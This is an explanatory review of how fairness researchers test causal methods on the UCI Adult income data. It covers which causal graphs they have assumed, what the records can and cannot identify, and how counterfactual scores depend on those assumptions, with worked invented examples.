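# Assumed causal graphs as ground truth for fairness tests on the UCI Adult income data

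## The Adult data and the causal effects it does not record

The UCI Adult dataset is a public table of 48,842 people who took part in a US government survey in March 1994. It lists fourteen attributes for each person, including age, education, occupation, race and sex, and a label showing whether their income was above $50,000. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it to test how well a program can predict the income label from the attributes. Because the table includes sex and race, it has also become the standard test case in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated predictions disadvantage particular groups and how to prevent it. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than three hundred fairness papers that had used the dataset. It is still in use, for example as one of three benchmarks in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

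Some of this research tries to determine whether a person's income, or a program's prediction of it, would have been different had the person's sex or race been different. Adult does not contain the answer. Researchers who want to test causal methods on it therefore adopt a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which, without having established that the graph is correct. They use the graph to compute effects, called reference effects, and score methods by how closely their results match them. The value of the score depends on the graph being correct, which the Adult records can only partly confirm.

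### Where the records come from

Barry Becker extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a dataset library at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's documentation, *Adult* (1996), gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several Census Bureau products. The documentation of a larger sister dataset, Census-Income (KDD), led Ding and colleagues to start with the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, the household survey used for the official US unemployment figures. They then matched Adult to it column by column, keeping a variable only if every Adult row had an exact counterpart. Apart from two exceptions, this worked, which is good evidence that they had the right source. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, probably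 because they could not reproduce one of Becker's filter conditions.

To get "reasonably clean records", Becker kept only respondents who met four conditions listed on the UCI page: they were at least 17 (AAGE>16), had an income above $100 (AGI>100), had a survey weight above 1 (AFNLWGT>1) and worked at least one hour a week (HRSWK>0). The Census Bureau uses the survey weight to scale the sample up to the population. The other three conditions select people by their own characteristics, and excluding everyone without working hours can create associations between variables that no causal arrow explains.

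The remaining columns mix numbers and categories. Age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses are numbers. Education appears twice, as a category and as a rank from 1 to 16. Work class separates private employees from the self-employed and from government staff, and occupation has fourteen broad groups. Other columns record marital status, native country, and "relationship", which is the person's role in the household, with values such as Husband, Wife and Own-child. Sex has two values and race has five. Of the 48,842 people, 32,650 are men, and about 86% are White. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 3,620 records with a missing value, mostly in work class or occupation. Many researchers delete these and use the other 45,222, about a quarter of which have incomes above $50,000.

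Even the outcome that Adult does record, whether income exceeds $50,000, comes with error. Le Quy and colleagues quote a note to the sister dataset, which says that Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, a tax concept, and not from total income. The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, and critics have objected to it. The income values behind the label are also imperfect, as the datasheet in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) makes clear, because people tend to under-report income to interviewers, and the Census Bureau filled in some missing answers and capped some large amounts.

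### From arrows to effects

In a causal graph for Adult, sex would be the protected attribute, the trait whose influence is being studied. A small graph might have arrows from sex to occupation, from occupation to income, and from sex directly to income. The arrows never form a cycle. Occupation is a mediator here, a variable on a causal path between the protected attribute and the outcome. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) stress that the missing arrows in such a graph encode its assumptions. Including an arrow from sex to income allows for a direct effect, which may be zero. Omitting an arrow from native country to income is a much stronger assumption, because it means that country of origin can affect income only through the other variables in the graph, such as education.

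Calculating the size of a causal effect requires a structural causal model, which adds to the graph an equation for each variable and a noise term for everything the graph leaves out. The small example below uses invented numbers and is modeled on the university admissions example in Plečko and Bareinboim. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let X be 1 for people in managerial or professional occupations, and let Y be 1 for incomes above $50,000. Each noise term U is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

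A = 1 if U_A < 0.5

X = 1 if U_X < 0.4 + 0.2·A

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.1·A + 0.3·X

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Intervening on sex means replacing the equation for A with A = 1 for everyone, then recomputing X and Y. This differs from both selecting the men in the table and overwriting the sex column. In Adult, for example, changing a record's sex from female to male but leaving "Wife" in the relationship column produces a combination the survey's categories don't allow. An intervention on sex must also update relationship, occupation, hours and any other variables the graph places downstream of sex.

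A counterfactual concerns one particular person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) set out the standard three-step calculation in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The invented model is small enough to work through the steps by hand. The example used here is a woman outside the managerial and professional occupations whose income is below the line.

1. Abduction: infer her noise terms from her record. Since X = 0, her U_X must be at least 0.4, and since Y = 0, her U_Y must be at least 0.1.
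2. Action: set A to 1.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest. The threshold for X has moved from 0.4 to 0.6, and a number somewhere between 0.4 and 1 falls below it with probability 1/3. With the better occupation her chance of a high income is 4/9, without it 1/9. Together that makes 2/9, or about 0.22.

Most tests on Adult concern averages over many people. The total effect of sex is the average outcome if everyone were a man minus the average outcome if everyone were a woman, through all causal paths. The direct effect follows only the arrow from sex to income. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define it with a nested quantity, Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if the protected attribute were a but the mediator M kept the value it would have had under a′. With occupation as the mediator in Adult, this is the income women would have if they were paid as men but kept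 the occupations they have as women. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect leaves the indirect effect, which runs through the mediator.

A path-specific effect applies the same idea to any chosen set of paths. Someone might regard the path from sex through occupation to income as acceptable and the path through marital status as discriminatory, or the reverse. Nabi and Shpitser treat discrimination as effects along disallowed paths and leave the choice of paths to domain experts. In their example, requiring a physical fitness test may be fair for construction work but unfair for accounting.

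All these quantities refer to worlds that did not happen, so the next step is to ask when real records determine them. That property is identification: given the assumptions of the graph, one can compute the effect from the distribution of the recorded data. The simplest route is adjustment. Suppose a set of recorded variables C accounts for every non-causal association between A and Y. Then

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) · P(C = c)

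In words, compare the groups within each level of C and average the levels in the proportions of the whole population. For race in Adult, C might contain native country, which goes together with race without being its effect. The direct effect has a formula of the same kind, in which M is the mediator and a′ the baseline group:

Σ_m [P(Y = 1 | a, m) − P(Y = 1 | a′, m)] · P(m | a′)

This second formula also requires that nothing unrecorded influence both the mediator and the outcome. If parental wealth helps people into managerial jobs and also raises their income in other ways, it is a hidden common cause, and the records no longer determine the direct effect of sex. Nabi and Shpitser argue that if the effect that represents discrimination is not identified, nobody can remove it without further assumptions, and that admitting this is better than making a wrong correction.

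Counterfactual fairness turns these ideas into a requirement on predictions. Kusner and colleagues count a predictor Ŷ as fair if, for a person with protected attribute a and other recorded attributes x,

P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

for every prediction y and every alternative value a′. Here X stands for all the other attributes, and Ŷ_a′ is the prediction the person would have received under a′. A predictor passes if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Age would qualify under most graphs for Adult, but occupation generally would not. In the invented model, a program that looks at nothing but occupation never sees anyone's sex, yet the woman above would have had a one-in-three chance of a different occupation as a man, and therefore of a different prediction. Leaving the sex column out does not secure counterfactual fairness.

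### The recorded label and the missing one

Adult records enough to check many fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires that a program put men and women in the high-income class at equal rates. Equalized odds requires those rates to be equal among people with the same true class. A researcher can check both using the program's predictions and Adult's sex and income columns.

The income label in Adult is the ground truth for a prediction task, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) calls it a "ground-truth variable". It records whether a given woman's income was above $50,000. A causal test requires knowing whether her income would have been above $50,000 had she been a man, which Adult does not record.

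Group differences also leave the causal effects unknown. *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees, reports that Adult's "intrinsic discrimination level" by sex is 19.45%. This is an association, meaning that the share of men in the high-income class is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. It equals the total effect of sex only if the influence of sex produces the whole difference, and it doesn't show how much of that effect operates through occupation, hours or marriage.

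A researcher can run the prediction program on any input, but nobody knows which input would describe a given woman had she been a man. She might still have been a clerk, worked 35 hours a week and been divorced, or some of these might have been different. The program will return a prediction for each version of the record, but to choose the right version, the researcher needs the counterfactual values of everything downstream of sex, which have to come from the causal graph and its equations.

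### Why no amount of analysis recovers it

Each person in Adult appears once, with one sex and one race. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that a person's outcomes under two values of the protected attribute can never be observed together. They also cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never suffice to recover counterfactual distributions. A larger sample would not help, because each added person would also be recorded with only one sex and one race.

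The invented model can be altered to give different counterfactual answers without changing the records it generates. In the original, the same noise terms apply to a person whether man or woman. In the altered version, everyone has two unrelated sets of random numbers, one for life as a man and one for life as a woman. The woman from the earlier example then has a 0.38 chance of a high income as a man, which is the rate among men, because her record as a woman carries no information about her life as a man. The original model gave her a 0.22 chance. Changing everyone from woman to man would lift 16% of people over the income line and push nobody below it in the original model, but would lift about 30% and push down about 14% in the altered one. The two models would give the same results even in an experiment that assigned sex and occupation at random. This is why Kusner and colleagues describe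 structural equations as generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and write that the rest of a model is conjecture once it has passed the tests that are possible.

Average effects are less demanding, and a randomized experiment would reveal them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling*, call such trials the gold standard, because random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment. But no one can assign sex or race to survey respondents. Some people conclude that such traits cannot be causes. Kusner and colleagues disagree, and treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which are feasible. For example, experimenters have varied the race that employers perceive by sending them identical résumés under different names. But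 employers' replies to résumés do not show the effect of race on whether someone's income passes $50,000.

The lack of an experiment matters more for some effects than for others. Nabi and Shpitser observe that sex is determined more or less at random at conception, so few background causes can produce a spurious link between sex and income in the population at birth. Such causes are a greater concern for race, because children inherit it together with their parents' neighborhood and wealth. To split the effect of either trait into paths, one would also want occupation and working hours to be assigned at random, and they are not.

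Adjustment could partly compensate for this if Adult recorded enough. The 1994 survey file that Ding and colleagues searched has more than 400 candidate variables, and Adult keeps fourteen attributes. It does not record parents' income, years of work experience, the employer, the state of residence or the number of children, any of which might influence two recorded variables at once. It also no longer links members of the same household, although some people in the table live together, according to the datasheet in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. If one spouse works less because the other earns more, one person's record depends partly on another's, and a causal graph for a single person cannot represent that dependence.

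The data also cannot determine which graph is correct. If a graph is correct, the independences it implies between recorded variables must hold, and researchers can test them. For example, if a graph for Adult has no path of any kind between sex and native country, the two should be unrelated in the table. But several graphs often imply the same independences, so causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, often return a set of candidates. Cheng and colleagues give an example with three variables that all have arrows between them, where the direction of an arrow cannot be determined from the data. Adult adds a further difficulty because it records each person at only one point in time. It can show that someone is divorced and works fifty hours a week, but not which came first.

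Zanna and Sano (2025) state in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* that Adult has no verified causal graph, so no one can use it to check whether a path an algorithm finds reflects a real mechanism. Cheng and colleagues note the same lack in real-world data generally, where researchers often substitute earlier empirical estimates for the truth. The other common substitute is a causal model. To test whether ordinary predictors of law students' grades were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that one of their own causal models was true, fitted it to the data and drew the counterfactuals from it.

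### One table, two effects

The invented model above produces the following table when A = 1 and A = 0 are equally common. To see how much depends on the choice of graph, we can imagine a researcher who has only these numbers and does not know what the letters stand for.

| | Share with X = 1 | P(Y = 1) if X = 1 | P(Y = 1) if X = 0 | P(Y = 1) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
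| A = 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The last column follows from the others because 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.38 and 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.22.

Suppose A causes X, as sex may influence occupation, and no unrecorded variable confounds the effects. The total effect of A is the difference between the groups in the probability that Y = 1, which is 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16. The direct effect is the change in that probability when A goes from 0 to 1 but X keeps the distribution it has when A = 0. This effect is 0.10, because the change is 0.10 whether X is 1 or 0. The remaining 0.06 is the effect through X. A = 1 raises the share with X = 1 by 20 percentage points, and X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 by 0.30, which gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

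Suppose instead that A does not cause X but the two share a cause, as family ancestry influences both race and native country, and that this cause affects Y only through A and X. The difference in X between the groups is then no longer an effect of A, so the researcher has to adjust for X. Half of all people have X = 1. If everyone had A = 1, the probability of Y = 1 would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35, and if everyone had A = 0, it would be 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. The total effect is 0.10, all of it direct, and the 0.06 that was an indirect effect when A caused X is now a spurious association.

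Both graphs reproduce every number in the table, so no statistical test on A, X and Y can distinguish between them, however many records there are. Other graphs are also possible. If A causes X but a hidden trait influences both X and Y, the total effect is still 0.16, but splitting it into 0.10 and 0.06 is no longer justified.

An association can differ from the causal effect by much more than it does in this table. Nabi and Shpitser construct a hiring example in which employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without, which looks like no discrimination, or a slight preference for applicants with convictions. In the example, gender influences both convictions and hiring, and nearly all the men but almost none of the women have convictions. After adjustment for gender, the hiring rate would be 3.5% if everyone had a conviction and 12.5% if no one did.

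Whether a method's estimate on Adult counts as an error therefore depends on the assumed graph. An estimated total effect of 0.10 from the table above is exactly right if A and X share a cause, but it misses more than a third of the effect if A causes X.

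## The causal graphs researchers have assumed for Adult

Adult came without a causal graph, so researchers who need one draw it themselves, generate it with an algorithm, or borrow somebody else's. These graphs mostly place age, sex, race and native country first and income last. They differ in how education, marriage and work fit in between, and researchers must get that part right to separate the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects.

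### Arrows from an algorithm

The oldest of these graphs comes largely from the data. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, ran the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, on eleven of Adult's attributes. PC starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then deletes the connection between two variables if they are unrelated among people who are alike on some set of other variables. The pattern of deletions determines the direction of some of the remaining connections.

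Before running the algorithm, Zhang, Wu and Wu used their own judgment to sort the attributes into three tiers by time. The first tier held sex, age, native country and race, the second held education and marital status, and the third held everything else. They did not allow arrows from a later tier to an earlier one, so the algorithm could not have drawn an arrow from occupation to marital status, whatever the data. Education and marital status were in the same tier, so the algorithm determined any arrow between them.

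They also reduced every attribute to two values, because PC's running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes and values. A companion paper, *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016), reports that PC took 52 seconds on the two-valued version of Adult and about 75 minutes on the original. Reducing attributes to two values can also change the graph. Suppose education influences both occupation and weekly hours, which are otherwise unconnected. Among people with the same education, occupation and hours would be unrelated, so PC would delete the connection between them. With only two education categories, people in the same category still differ in education, so some association would remain and PC might wrongly keep an arrow.

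PC also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones, so its graphs contain no hidden common causes, regardless of the data.

Without rules like the tiers, an algorithm can produce absurd arrows. Users of D-BIAS, an interactive tool for editing causal graphs, had to correct an arrow from marital status to gender. That correction is easy because getting married does not change a person's sex. An arrow between education and marital status is harder to edit because common knowledge supports both directions, so two careful editors could end up with different graphs.

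Zhang, Wu and Wu also allow arrows to be deleted for a reason unrelated to their plausibility. Suppose sex influences education, and education influences income partly through marital status and partly in other ways. The data then do not determine the effect of sex through marital status, because education lies both on paths that pass through marital status and on paths that do not. In such cases their procedure deletes arrows into the outcome until this problem is gone. They reason that the owner of a dataset may want to prevent discrimination even when it cannot be measured. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". If the original graph expressed what the researchers believed, they have no grounds to expect that a repair made in the altered graph will produce fair decisions in the real world.

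*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses the graph by Zhang, Wu and Wu to measure unfairness on Adult "in the absence of ground-truth" causal models. PC found that graph's arrows in two-valued data ten years earlier, and they are now used as the standard for scoring new methods.

### Two hidden causes that disappeared

Nabi and Shpitser drew their Adult graph by hand and present it without a derivation. The first stage contains sex, age and nationality, followed by marital status, education, three job variables (occupation, weekly hours and work class), and finally income. Each stage has arrows to all later stages. The graph omits race, household role and capital gains.

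The graph also has two hidden common causes, one of marital status and income, and the other of education and the job variables. Nabi and Shpitser don't say what these might be, but parental wealth could plausibly be either one.

Nabi and Shpitser set out to remove the direct effect of sex on income together with every effect that runs through marital status. Combining these effects makes the calculation possible. To compute the combined effect, they switch sex from one value to the other along the arrows into marital status and income, and hold it fixed along the arrows into education and the job variables. Each hidden cause then connects variables for which sex is handled the same way. Computing the direct effect alone would require switching sex for income while holding it fixed for marital status. These two variables share a hidden cause, so according to Nabi and Shpitser, the records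 do not determine the direct effect.

In an invented example, half of the women and half of the men have wealthy parents, and having wealthy parents raises the chance of a high income from 10% to 50%. Neither sex nor marriage affects income. Wealthy parents also make marriage more likely, raising the rate from 20% to 60% for women and from 70% to 90% for men. Among married people, 75% of the women then have wealthy parents but only 56% of the men. Among unmarried people, the shares are 33% and 25%. Men therefore have high incomes less often than women of the same marital status. The usual formula gives a direct effect of −5 percentage points for being a man and an indirect effect of +5 points through marriage, although both true effects are zero.

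Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) uses the same variables in the same order, and describes the graph as identical to Nabi and Shpitser's "except for the latent variables", which are the two hidden causes. Leaving them out does not change the formula for the average effect that Chiappa sets out to remove, which is the same combination of direct and marital-status effects. It does matter for the direct effect alone, which cannot be computed from the records under Nabi and Shpitser's graph but can be estimated with an ordinary regression under Chiappa's. The data are the same, so only the decision to leave out the hidden causes makes that estimate possible.

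Chiappa was aware of the general problem and suggested in the same paper that a model with an explicit hidden variable might still learn the missing quantities. This is possible, but the model needs assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves, and they can't be checked against Adult because it doesn't record that variable.

### Which came first, the degree or the wedding

Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, also built a graph by judgment and based a simulator on it. In this graph, education influences work class, which influences occupation and marital status. Marital status influences household role. Weekly hours and capital gains depend on the earlier variables, and income comes last. Johansson calls Nabi and Shpitser's graph "very similar", except that in their graph marital status causes education rather than the reverse.

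Nabi and Shpitser's graph also has an arrow from marital status to work class, which Johansson's graph reverses. Johansson's equations give each variable its own independent noise, so they also leave out the two hidden causes.

The order of education and marriage doesn't matter for the total effect of sex, because both come after sex in either graph, but it matters a lot for the effect of education on income. In Nabi and Shpitser's graph, marital status influences both education and income, so a researcher has to compare people with the same marital status. In Johansson's graph, education affects income partly through marriage, so the same comparison would wrongly remove part of the effect. The order also changes which paths from sex to income go through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's disallowed paths include one from sex to marital status to education to income, which doesn't exist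 in Johansson's graph.

Some people marry and then leave school or go back to it, while others finish their degrees before marrying. A graph without cycles can have only one arrow between marital status and education, so the same direction must apply to everyone in the data.

### Grouping the variables

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model avoids drawing arrows between individual variables. It has four parts: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The protected attribute and the confounders may be associated for unrecorded reasons. Both influence the mediators, and all three influence the outcome. Variables within a group may affect one another in any way that does not form a cycle.

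If sex is the protected attribute in Adult, age, race and native country would be the confounders, and education, marital status and the job variables would be the mediators. Nabi and Shpitser could then agree with Johansson on which variables belong in each group while disagreeing about the order of education and marriage. The total effect, the direct effect and the indirect effect through all the mediators together would be the same under either order. But a researcher who only groups the variables can't separate the effect through marriage from the effect through education, which Nabi and Shpitser wanted to do.

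Grouping variables does not help with hidden causes either. The standard fairness model does not allow an unrecorded variable that influences both a mediator and the outcome, such as the one Nabi and Shpitser drew between marital status and income. Anyone who thinks that variable exists cannot use the model's direct effect.

Grouping the variables takes judgment. Chikahara combines variables for a different method and puts education and native country together as "demographic information". The grouping above separates the two because sex can influence how long people stay in school but not where they were born.

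Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, use two even simpler graphs, each named after a type of neural network. The networks are variational autoencoders, which compress a record into a few hidden numbers and then reconstruct the record from them. In both graphs A is sex and Y is income. X_α contains age, race and native country, which sex does not affect, and X_β contains work class, education, marital status, occupation, household role and weekly hours, which it does. The graph named CVAE has a single hidden variable U:

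X_α = f_α(U), X_β = f_β(U, A), Y = f_Y(U, A)

The graph named DCEVAE splits the hidden variable in two:

X_α = f_α(U_α), X_β = f_β(U_β, A), Y = f_Y(U_α, U_β, A)

Neither graph has an arrow from X_β to Y. If the equations were correct, giving someone more education or a different occupation would not change their income, and the whole effect of sex on income would be direct. People with more education would still have higher incomes, but only because the same hidden variable influences both. Chiappa did the opposite, removing the hidden causes and keeping the arrows from education and work to income.

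If its two hidden variables are independent, the DCEVAE graph also implies that age and marital status are independent. That is hard to believe, because the table includes seventeen-year-olds, who are less likely to be married than older adults.

The origins of the graphs help explain these features. Zuo and colleagues credit the CVAE graph to a 2015 paper by Sohn, Lee and Yan about a general type of neural network, and the DCEVAE graph to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues, whose grouping of the Adult variables they also follow. The arrows describe what each part of the network receives as input. The missing arrows into income may matter little for a test of counterfactual fairness, which depends mainly on how a person's recorded attributes would change with their sex, but they would be a serious defect in a study of why women in Adult have lower incomes. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge in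 an appendix that the causal model behind the real data is unknown and that they had to assume one.

| Graph | Origin of the arrows | Education and marital status | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu | PC algorithm, within time tiers set by hand | Same tier, any arrow left to the algorithm | None, because PC assumes there are none |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Judgment | Marital status causes education | One of marital status and income, one of education and the job variables |
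| Chiappa | Same arrows as Nabi and Shpitser | Marital status causes education | None |
| Johansson | Judgment | Marital status is a later consequence of education | None |
| CVAE, in Zuo and colleagues | Design of a neural network, variables grouped by judgment | Same group, no arrow | One, of everything except sex |
| DCEVAE, in Zuo and colleagues | Design of a neural network, variables grouped by judgment | Same group, no arrow | One of age, race, native country and income, one of the other attributes and income |

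### A "widely accepted causal model"

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) present a neural network meant to remove the causal effect of a protected attribute from predictions without being given a causal graph. They test it on Adult, with race as the protected attribute. In a footnote, they concede that researchers have heavily criticized the dataset for sampling bias and an arbitrary income threshold, but say they included it anyway because of its "widely accepted causal model" and its use as a benchmark in similar studies. The only citation for these reasons is a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, which, from its placement, seems to support the point about benchmarks. In an earlier workshop paper, also called *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2024) similarly described the graphs for Adult and a dataset of law students as "widely agreed upon in the causal fairness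 community".

FairPFN does not need the graph to make predictions, but Robertson and colleagues fit a causal model to it, generate counterfactual records from that model and use them to measure how much race still affects the predictions. They justify their method by arguing that correct causal graphs are hard to obtain, and warn that a wrong graph can invalidate fairness metrics and create a false sense of security. Their Adult test nevertheless depends on a correct graph. The 2025 paper refers to "established causal graphs" in the main text but "Assumed causal graphs" in the caption.

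It is not clear which graph is the accepted one. The six in the table differ on whether marriage comes before education, whether education affects income, and whether anything unrecorded links marriage to income. Robertson and colleagues also treat race as having no causes, which rules out a shared cause of race and native country, such as family ancestry. They adopt this simplification from Kusner and colleagues and note that Plečko and Bareinboim reject it. In the 2025 paper, Robertson and colleagues also add two arrows to Kusner and colleagues' graph for the law students, because the additions have "a plausible temporal explanation". The additions may well be an improvement, but they change one of the two graphs that Robertson and colleagues had described as widely agreed upon.

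Even if every paper used the same arrows, that would be little evidence that the arrows were right. Agreement counts as evidence when people reach it independently, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, and few of the Adult graphs were developed independently. Chiappa's graph is Nabi and Shpitser's without the hidden causes, Chikahara's is Zhang, Wu and Wu's, and Zuo and colleagues follow Kim and colleagues. Johansson knew Nabi and Shpitser's graph but made new choices, and reached a different conclusion about marriage.

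A small error shows how details get passed along in this literature. Zhang, Wu and Wu give the size of Adult as 65,123 records, and Zuo and colleagues give the same figure seven years later. Adult has 48,842 records, of which 16,281 form the standard test set. Those two numbers add up to 65,123, so someone probably counted the test set twice. Two teams are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so they most likely took the number from a common source, perhaps a data file already in circulation. The error went uncorrected even though a row count takes seconds to check, and a hidden cause missing from a causal graph is much harder to notice.

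Reusing a graph is useful because it lets researchers compare methods scored against it, whether or not the graph is correct. Some of the shared assumptions are also sound, such as that occupation does not cause age and marriage does not cause sex. We know these from ordinary knowledge about time and biology, so they would be just as certain if only one paper had made them. We have no comparable knowledge about whether marital status and income share a hidden cause. Only one hand-drawn graph includes such a cause, and Chiappa copied that graph but left the hidden cause out.

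## Scoring fairness methods on the real records through an assumed graph

The Adult table doesn't show what each person's record would have been with a different sex or race, but researchers can generate that record from a causal graph they have chosen. They then run a predictor on both versions of the record and count any difference in its output as unfairness. The people and the predictor are real, but half of the records compared come from the assumed graph.

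### From a record to a score

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues ran such a test on data about law students, and many later tests on Adult are variants of it. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Fit a model for each variable, with its assumed causes as inputs. If the graph has arrows from age, sex and education into weekly hours, the researcher trains a model to predict hours from those three.
2. Infer each person's noise terms. If the model predicts 36 hours for a woman of a certain age and education, and she works 40, her noise term for hours is +4.
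3. Change the protected attribute.
4. Recompute everything downstream, following the arrows and keeping the noise terms. If the model predicts 43 hours for a man of the same age and education, the woman's counterfactual record has 47. If sex also influences education, the researcher has to recompute education first.
5. Run the predictor on the original record and on the counterfactual one.
6. Measure the difference between the two outputs.

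Step 2 is easy for numeric variables such as hours, where the noise term is the recorded value minus the predicted one. Occupation is a category, so subtraction doesn't work, and many values of the noise term are consistent with a clerk's record. The researcher needs a rule for choosing among them but can't tell from the records which rule is right.

The test result depends on the fitted equations as well as the predictor. Kusner and colleagues found that their ordinary predictors of law students' grades were unfair with respect to race but seemed fair with respect to sex. They attributed the result for sex to a very weak link in the fitted model between sex and the students' earlier grades and test scores. If changing a student's sex barely changes the rest of the record, almost any predictor will pass the test for sex.

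The direction of a single arrow can also decide the outcome. In the invented table used earlier, A is the protected attribute, X = 1 means a managerial or professional job, and Y = 1 means a high income. Suppose a predictor ignores A and outputs the share of people with the same X who have high incomes. Of the people with X = 1, 60% have A = 1, so it outputs 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.46 for them. For people with X = 0, it outputs 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14.

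If A causes X, changing everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 raises the share with X = 1 by 20 percentage points. The average prediction then rises by 0.20 × (0.46 − 0.14) = 0.064. If A and X only share a cause, changing A changes neither X nor the predictions. The same predictor on the same records is therefore unfair in the first case and fair in the second.

In step 6, researchers also choose whether to average the signed differences or look at their size for each person. Suppose someone tries to fix the predictor by subtracting 0.064 from the output for everyone with A = 1. If A causes X, the average effect is now exactly zero. But in the original invented model, where each person keeps the same noise terms, everyone's prediction still changes. Changing A from 0 to 1 gives 20% of people a managerial job and raises their prediction by 0.256, while the prediction for the other 80% falls by 0.064.

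### Early estimates of the effect of sex

The first results on Adult are more about the recorded incomes than about any predictor. In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu used their graph to estimate two effects of being a man on the probability of a high income. The direct effect was 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the effect along all paths through marital status was 0.175. They counted an effect above 0.05 as discrimination, a threshold taken from British legislation of 1975. They concluded that Adult contains significant indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination.

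Zhang, Wu and Wu then repaired the data with an algorithm that changes the probabilities of a high income given its causes as little as possible while keeping each effect at or below 0.05, and generates new records from the result. In the new records, the direct effect was 0.013 and the effect through marital status was 0.049. They measured these effects with the same algorithm that had found the original ones, and they present the results as a sign that the discrimination is gone. However, one would expect a value like 0.049 from a repair algorithm that must stay within 0.05 and otherwise change as little as possible, so it shows that the algorithm worked as specified.

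Nabi and Shpitser estimated a single number for the direct effect and the paths through marital status together. They fitted a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the other variables. With those models, the effect is approximately

exp(b_AY + b_AM · b_MY + b_AM · b_ML · b_LY + …)

where A is sex, M marital status, L education and Y income, and b_AM is the coefficient of sex in the regression for marital status. Each term multiplies the coefficients along one disallowed path. The result was an odds ratio of 3.16. In other words, a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex and marital status were what they would have been had she been a man, while her education and job responded to sex only through that change in marital status.

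They then refitted the model with this odds ratio constrained to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate, at about 75%, because about three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes.

Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from using fewer variables. The unconstrained model uses all the recorded variables, but the constrained one predicts a new person's income only from sex, age and nationality, and averages over marital status, education and the job variables. Nabi and Shpitser argue that this is necessary because a new applicant's marital status and job come from the unfair world, while the constrained model describes a fair one. Dropping only the sex column kept accuracy at 82%, but they reject this method because it does not remove the effect they set out to remove.

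The odds ratio and the two probability differences are hard to compare. An odds ratio of 3.16 would raise a 10% chance of a high income by 16 points and a 50% chance by 26 points. Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio covers paths that Zhang, Wu and Wu measured separately, and the two graphs have different arrows. Zhang, Wu and Wu also reduced every variable to two values, while Nabi and Shpitser used a regression formula that is most accurate when the outcome is rare, and high incomes are not rare in Adult.

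Both teams' results can be roughly compared with the raw gap between men and women. About 11% of the women in Adult and 30% of the men have high incomes, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 3.6 and a raw difference of about 0.195. Zhang, Wu and Wu's two effects add up to 0.200, although they point out that such effects need not sum to the total. Both teams' effects are therefore close to the raw gap. Their agreement on the overall size is weak evidence for either graph, because sex has no causes in either graph and its total effect must then equal the raw gap.

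Later researchers have nonetheless used one of these estimates to support another. In *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated that the effect of sex on income in Adult is 0.176, and called this consistent with Zhang, Wu and Wu's conclusion. They assumed that sex affects income only through a hidden variable, a "stereotype held by the society", of which marital status and the other later attributes are indirect signs. Their 0.176 is therefore the whole effect of sex, while Zhang, Wu and Wu's 0.175 covers only the paths through marital status. Their graph also has no direct arrow from sex to income, so they could not have found direct discrimination. Xu and colleagues compared their method with its rivals on artificial data because, they write, real datasets come without true causal effects.

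### FairPFN and its counterfactual reference

FairPFN, a neural network by Robertson and colleagues, makes its predictions without a graph. They trained it for about three days on data from roughly 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, they generated a biased outcome, which the protected attribute influences, and a fair outcome, for which they removed the arrows leaving that attribute. The network learned to predict the fair outcome from the biased data. On Adult, it receives the table with race marked as the protected attribute.

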